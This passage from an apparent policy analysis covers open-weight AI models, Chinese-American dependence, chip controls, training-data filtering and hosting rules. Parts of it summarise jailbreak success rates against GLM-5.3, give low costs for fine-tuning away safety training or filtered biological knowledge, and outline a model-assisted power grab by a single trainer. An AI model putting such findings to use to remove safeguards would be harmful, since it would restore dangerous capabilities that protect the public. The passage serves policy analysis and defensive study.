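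### Dependence on Chinese models is a separate problem

Much of the American debate about nationality is about business. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, relaying a CNBC report, says that Chinese laboratories supplied 73 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the latest week tracked to 3 December 2026, and American ones 19 per cent. Companies that build on these models have good reason to ask what happens if the supply stops. Thorbecke thinks a cut-off could be even more damaging to foreign startups and research institutions than to the Chinese industry.

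If new releases stopped, downloaded models would keep working, so the harm would come slowly. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, points out that companies also use each new release as a source of training data. Losing that source could cost them a lot of money and give Beijing some influence over them, but it would not kill anyone or bring down a power grid.

The two problems can call for opposite policies. People worried about dependence will want American and European companies to publish stronger models so that customers have an alternative, while those worried about catastrophic misuse will want fewer such models from any country once they reach dangerous levels of capability. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing models, dependence would get worse, but new dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly.

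If a country runs hospitals or power stations on models with a shared flaw, a failure could be catastrophic. The danger comes from both the flaw and the reliance on one model, and buying the model from a friendly country would not remove either.

### When one trainer keeps the strongest model

So far the danger has come from holders of a model whom nobody can stop. A trainer that keeps a much stronger model to itself creates a different danger. It could use the model to break into competitors' systems, manipulate an election, or help a government watch and control its citizens. At the extreme, it could help a small group take lasting control of a country, which would be a catastrophe even if no outsider misused a model.

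The trainer's identity matters a great deal when a single company holds the model, because the risk then depends on that company and the government that can command it. If many holders have the model, the risk depends on the worst few, and it hardly matters which company supplied them. The overall risk can be the same in both cases. If a thousand holders each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent, the same as for a single holder with a 1 per cent chance.

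Some holders of a model are more powerful than others, which the calculation leaves out. A trainer with a private model and tens of thousands of chips could attempt things that a criminal with one rented server could not. The trainer may also be easier to monitor, since governments know where the large laboratories are. That helps if the government is trying to restrain the laboratory, but may not if it is trying to use it.

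#### How openness could help

A company or government that holds a capable open-weight model can use it to defend itself, check what similar models can do, and keep working if a closed developer cuts off access. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a 2025 paper by Kapoor and colleagues that calls open weights "likely essential" for protection against "a reversal in corporate strategy". Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the main benefits of open release, because open release lets more countries and organisations influence AI development and governance.

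Companies that gain from open models make a similar case. Microsoft (2026) says in an industry letter that open weights give Americans more control over technology they rely on. Microsoft also sells the computing power people use to run open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for owning models rather than renting them, and gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and published its weights, data and code.

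Restricting weights also gives someone the power to decide who can have them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that open models are not inherently safe, but warns that a government could use controls built into chips to suppress competitors or deny computing power for political reasons. The same concern applies to any scheme in which a few companies decide who counts as a trusted user. Commey's model accounts for this risk by including possible one-time losses from closed policies, such as political capture. As those losses increase across the range Commey considers, the share of cases in which controlled access is the best policy falls from 26 per cent to 13 per cent.

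#### Why it may not help much

An open model is a weak check if it is far behind closed models. Mozilla estimates the lag at 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could reach nine months. At the pace Mozilla gives for closed models, that would raise the ratio to about 3.1. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, although a change in the index accounts for some of that gap. A trainer's unreleased model could be even further ahead.

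Even an equally good model is little help to those who can run only a few copies of it. Where attack is easier than defence, as in biology, giving everyone the model may increase the danger from small groups without protecting anyone from a large group that can run many copies.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks openness could eventually concentrate power. He argues that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier AI, and that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. His employer sells closed models, but the mechanism is conceivable. If no company could recover the cost of training, governments might be the only ones still paying for it, and a few states would then decide what everyone could use.

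Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. The limited evidence so far favours this reply. UA.News reports that spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between January and November 2026 while the average token price fell by 83 per cent, so cheap models did not stop customers from paying for AI. But those figures come from one marketplace and don't show whether the developers of the best models can cover their costs. Ball's argument is also awkward for anyone worried about catastrophe, because slower investment in the frontier would give defenders more time.

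A mix of open and closed models would limit both dangers better than having only one kind, if the open models stayed close enough to the closed ones to be useful but lacked the most dangerous skills. Nobody has found a reliable way to keep open models within those limits.

For now, the check that open models place on American companies depends mostly on a few Chinese developers and on Beijing's willingness to let them release their weights. Stronger open models from Meta, Nvidia or Mistral would make that check less fragile. But more developers, in more countries, could then be the first to release a model with a dangerous capability, and no single government could delay them all.

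## Which controls still work once weights are public?

No government can take GLM-5.3 back from people who have downloaded it. Controls can still slow the training of new models, change what information those models contain, or make attacks less likely to succeed. Several of the measures discussed in Washington in 2026 would do none of these things and would mainly change whose models American companies use.

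### Before training: fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies based in China seemed free to do this in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips.

A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also covers renting. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers and data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to give a company based in China, or one with a Chinese parent, more than a set amount of computing power from controlled chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*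 (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

For training a large model, 750 chips is not many. DeepSeek used 2,048 slightly weaker ones for V3. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to repeat the pre-training of V4. The rule could therefore slow a developer that trains on rented chips, as Moonshot reportedly fears.

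The same 750 chips could run more than 180 copies of GLM-5.3, at four H200s each. Chip controls do almost nothing to limit the use of models that are already public, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

The rule also has weaknesses as a limit on training. It counts the chips in one data centre, or in several that share work, so a company might avoid the rule by renting 700 in each of several unconnected data centres. That would suit serving customers better than pre-training, which needs the chips to work closely together. Companies could also use smuggled or Chinese-made chips. The rule may not survive a legal challenge either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it the power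 to restrict such sales. Congress has not passed the bill.

If startups publish their models partly because they are short of chips, chip controls probably delay each new model and make its developer somewhat more likely to publish it.

### Before release: tests and head starts

American government testers have mostly examined Chinese models after publication. CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released it, and on GLM-5.3 after 23 days. A report after release can still warn defenders, but it can't affect the decision to publish. CAISI and its British counterpart did test Kimi K3 before its weights were public, but only Beijing could have required Moonshot to wait for the results.

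Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, giving chosen defenders access before everyone else. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, protections that don't come with the download. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attacks, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

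The head start is therefore worth more than the safeguards, but Z.ai's partners had less than two weeks.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only safeguard so far that offers much resistance to someone who has the weights.

The best-known experiments are in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025). The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By comparison, a few hundred steps can undo protections that developers add after pre-training.

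The result is much less impressive when measured in dollars. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would take about ten hours on an H200, or around $50. The attacker also needs suitable text and the skill to use it. At three-quarters of a word per token, 305 million tokens is the length of about 2,300 books, including any repeated text. Assembling that much relevant material could be harder than paying for the chip time.

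Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can help predict how a mutation will affect a virus. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viruses but about as good at everything else. Larger models lost more of their ability on the virus tasks, which is encouraging because developers keep building larger models.

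The filter's protection was uneven, though. In the largest model, most of the decline in the ability to predict mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A filter can therefore work well on average but offer very little protection against one of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

The filtering was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins cost between $47 and $79 and brought it back to the level of an unfiltered one. The cost rose with model size, so restoring the knowledge in a model as large as GLM-5.3 would probably cost more, though nobody has published a test of this.

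Another approach is to filter individual tokens out of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes that a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, but that doing so would be quite expensive for an adversary. A company could then publish the filtered model and give trusted laboratories a fuller one. However, the costs that Maiwald and colleagues measured are low for anyone, at least for small models.

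The newest result makes filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and, during pre-training, also repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting such text correctly. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. If a factor of 20 also applied to the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the cost would rise from about $50 to about $1,000, which would stop more amateurs but not a funded group.

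Filtering only delays misuse until one competent person restores the removed knowledge and shares the result.

Filtering the pre-training text suits biology better than hacking, because a general assistant doesn't need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, but a good programming model has to understand how software fails. GLM-5.3 also gained its cyber skills through practice in post-training, so filtering might have made little difference. A developer that wanted to limit these skills would have to skip that practice, and no outsider can force it to.

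### After release: hosts and landlords

Truth on the Market argues that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. A law could require every host to screen requests and close abusive accounts, whatever the model's origin.

Such a law would bind customers who rely on a host, probably most users of the largest models, but it wouldn't affect anyone running a private copy. A careful attacker would switch to a private copy, but many criminals aren't careful, as the open directories in the South Korean bank case show.

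Requiring hosts to monitor their customers reduces unobserved use, but penalizing hosts for serving Chinese models may increase it. According to Lawfare, one idea in circulation is to make companies liable for hosting these models. If the liability is heavy enough, American hosts will drop them. Customers who still want the models will use a host abroad or rent a server and run their own copies, which could increase the number of unsupervised holders.

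Companies that rent out chips could check their customers too. The November rule already makes data centres look into who owns the companies they serve. If a data centre won't provide enough information, its supplier has to treat that as a warning sign. But the check is for Chinese ownership and matters only above about 750 chips, while a criminal needs just four to run GLM-5.3.

Lowering the threshold to four chips would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses and university laboratories, and criminals could still hijack someone else's account. Screening makes more sense for large clusters. It could stop someone with the weights from running thousands of copies at once, which matters for attacks that depend on scale, but it would not hinder a patient attacker running a single copy.

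### What Washington has proposed

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The plan appealed to officials who wanted to discourage Chinese AI without regulating it. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support.

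The two House committees went further in a report that makes 12 recommendations, none of which had become law, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The table lists the main American proposals and the two problems they might solve.

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | Effect on dangerous holders | Effect on American reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Chinese models from federal systems and contracts | In force only for DeepSeek, in civilian agencies | None | Lower in government |
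| Remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Recommended | None | Lower |
| Make companies disclose Chinese models publicly | Under discussion | None | Lower if customers object |
| List the AI components in each product | Recommended | None, but owners could repair shared flaws faster | Easier to measure |
| Share threat intelligence and report AI incidents | Recommended | Same number, but their attacks fail more often | None |
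| Sanction developers for distillation | Threatened | Might delay new ones | Lower |
| Subsidise American open-weight models | Recommended | Same number or more | Lower |

A procurement ban protects against hidden flaws, and a government has good reason to keep a foreign rival's model out of its most sensitive systems. A ban is also easier to impose before a product is widely used. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks. But the ban has no effect on misuse, because criminals don't sell to the federal government.

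Agencies may find it hard to comply. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A ban on named developers will also miss derivatives with new names unless agencies know which models their suppliers have built on.

For that reason, listing the components in each product is one of the more useful recommendations, even though it won't take the weights away from anyone who has them. Confidential reports to a government agency would be better than public lists on company websites, which would show an attacker who had perfected a malicious message for Qwen which products to target.

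#### Punishing distillation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. By November it had not done so.

Sanctions might lengthen the lag a little by making distillation riskier. They would also deter American companies from dealing with the developers concerned. But they punish developers for how they made a model, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. They would cover a harmless chatbot trained on Claude's answers but not a dangerous model built without copying. GLM-5.3 may well have gained its skill at building exploits without copying.

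Z.ai trained and released GLM-5.3 while it was on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it. Without the listing, the model might have been better or come out earlier.

#### Paying for an American alternative

The committees want a national programme to support American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal customers and lawful access to the best American models for training. Uren calls this the great idea in the report, because holding back Chinese laboratories hasn't worked as hoped and American companies need something to switch to. He adds that the government might run a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Congress was already working on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress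 advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

This is a sensible response to dependence. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor would be more likely to do so if there were a good American replacement.

The programme changes who supplies the model without limiting who can misuse it, since anyone who could download GLM-5.3 could also download its American competitor. Lawful access to closed models for training is approved distillation, which would help open models catch up faster and leave defenders less time.

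The government could reduce this problem by giving public computing power only to developers that agree to test a fine-tuned version of each model for dangerous skills, and to delay release if they find any. The shared testing facilities would make this practical. Washington can impose these terms on a company whose chips it is paying for, but not on Moonshot.

### The wrong side of the download

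The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5, applied to models that the company hosted itself. It did not reduce the number of parties holding the weights, because customers had never had them.

Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which anyone of any nationality could download and keep. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes the shutdown as an opportunity for Chinese developers.

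The directive to cut off foreign users might slow competitors, who can distil a hosted model, and hackers, who have used Claude in real attacks. But neither reason required shutting out a hospital in Canada, because Anthropic can ban the accounts of people who misuse the service. A nationality rule also blocks every foreign defender without stopping American criminals.

China's draft export rules, by contrast, exempt hosted services and require a licence for the first publication of a restricted model's weights. Controlling publication is a better way to prevent misuse than controlling hosted services. But the licence is supposed to be automatic, which means Beijing has so far promised to make little use of this control.

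American export law now restricts weights even less than before. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November chip rule removed entry 4E091, an unenforced control on the weights of advanced closed models. The entry had never covered published models, so no general rule on weights requires an American company to get a licence before publishing a model as strong as Fable 5, though the Commerce Department could still send that company a specific directive. Publication would give foreigners the model permanently, whereas in June the department objected to their even using one on Anthropic's servers.

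### Using the lag to prepare

If a capability will eventually become public, defenders can at least use the time before it does. Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Preventing a capability from spreading gets steadily harder as training gets cheaper, but once the first model has it, people know what to prepare for.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides the measures people could take with advance notice into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Vetting a model's users helps to avoid an attack on a hospital's computers, but it depends on controlling the model. Patching the hospital's software defends against the attack and keeping working backups helps remedy the damage, and neither depends on that control.

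#### What fits into 140 days

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use such a buffer. For the ability to build exploits, the buffer lasted 140 days, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

To close a hole in time, defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. If these steps take f, p and i days, the work is finished before the capability becomes public only when

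f + p + i ≤ 140.

If the software maker takes the customary 90 days to write the patch, 50 days remain for finding the flaw and installing the patch. If users take 30 days to install it, defenders must find the flaw within 20 days of the announcement, by 27 April. A browser maker that writes an urgent patch in two weeks and installs it automatically in one week could start writing it as late as 4 August.

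The buffer was long enough for some software but much too short for the rest. Companies such as Google could fix their own products and update most users without asking them. A power company that can switch off its control equipment only once a year would have needed a buffer several times as long.

Installing patches matters all the more because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Releasing a fix for any of the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing's participants found therefore protects people who install it, but may put those who don't at greater risk. Anthropic's total counts the flaws found and doesn't measure how many machines had been patched by 25 August.

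#### Who could use the time

Only the organisations Anthropic chose had access to Mythos Preview during the buffer. Volunteers who maintain widely used software benefited if a participant happened to examine their code, but they also had to deal with the reports. Averaged over the 140 days, 10,000 flaws come to more than 70 a day.

The June directive cut off defenders outside Glasswing from two of the strongest models available 66 days into the buffer, halfway through the period when they most needed them. A government that wanted to use the buffer would have widened defenders' access at that point.

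Nobody knew how long the buffer would last. Defenders who had planned for a year-long buffer would have run out of time with most of the work undone.

Going by the dates, 140 days was probably enough time for the best-run software but not for most of the organisations that use it. The South Korean breaches don't settle the question, because the attacker relied mostly on a different model, but they do show that some companies still had ordinary weaknesses.

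Glasswing also concentrated on defence in Bernardi's sense and did little about remedies, which may matter more for catastrophic risk. After an attack on a power grid, spare equipment, manual controls and practised recovery plans would limit the harm regardless of which model the attacker used or which flaw they exploited.

In biology, a buffer of four to eight months would be far too short to develop a vaccine and give it to most of the world, and defenders can't make a vaccine in advance for a disease that doesn't exist yet. They could use the time to tighten checks on who buys synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation. Lengthening the buffer is more valuable in biology than in cybersecurity. Chip controls and data filtering only cause delay, so they look more useful when somebody has a plan for using that time.

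### Rules for companies or rules for conduct

Many of the American measures target particular companies or groups of companies: DeepSeek in the federal ban, Z.ai on the Entity List, Anthropic in the June directive, and companies with Chinese parents in the chip rule. Others would apply to anyone who does a particular thing, such as hosting a capable model or publishing its weights.

Rules that target particular actors are quick to write and fairly easy to enforce while the actor still controls something. They suit chips, because a supplier can find out who its customer is. They also suit procurement, where the worry is that a particular government might have influenced the model. They work badly once weights are public. DeepSeek no longer decides who uses V4, and a user may be a citizen of the country that wrote the rule. Just Security similarly objects that export controls on open models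 do little about domestic misuse.

Rules about conduct, which Tech Policy Press favours, would cover an American equivalent of GLM-5.3 as well as the Chinese model itself. But legislators would have to define the dangerous activity without banning the work of security testers. The rules would also apply only within their jurisdiction, so a California requirement to test models before publishing them wouldn't bind a company in Beijing.

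The most useful rule on developers' conduct for limiting misuse would apply just before they publish a model's weights. If the model might have a new dangerous skill, its developer would have to test a version without its refusals, give defenders access, and wait long enough for them to act. The wait could be longer for a model that helps with biology than for one that finds browser flaws. China's draft already includes a licensing step at that point, but there is no public sign that the step includes a safety test. The United States has testers but no equivalent licensing step.
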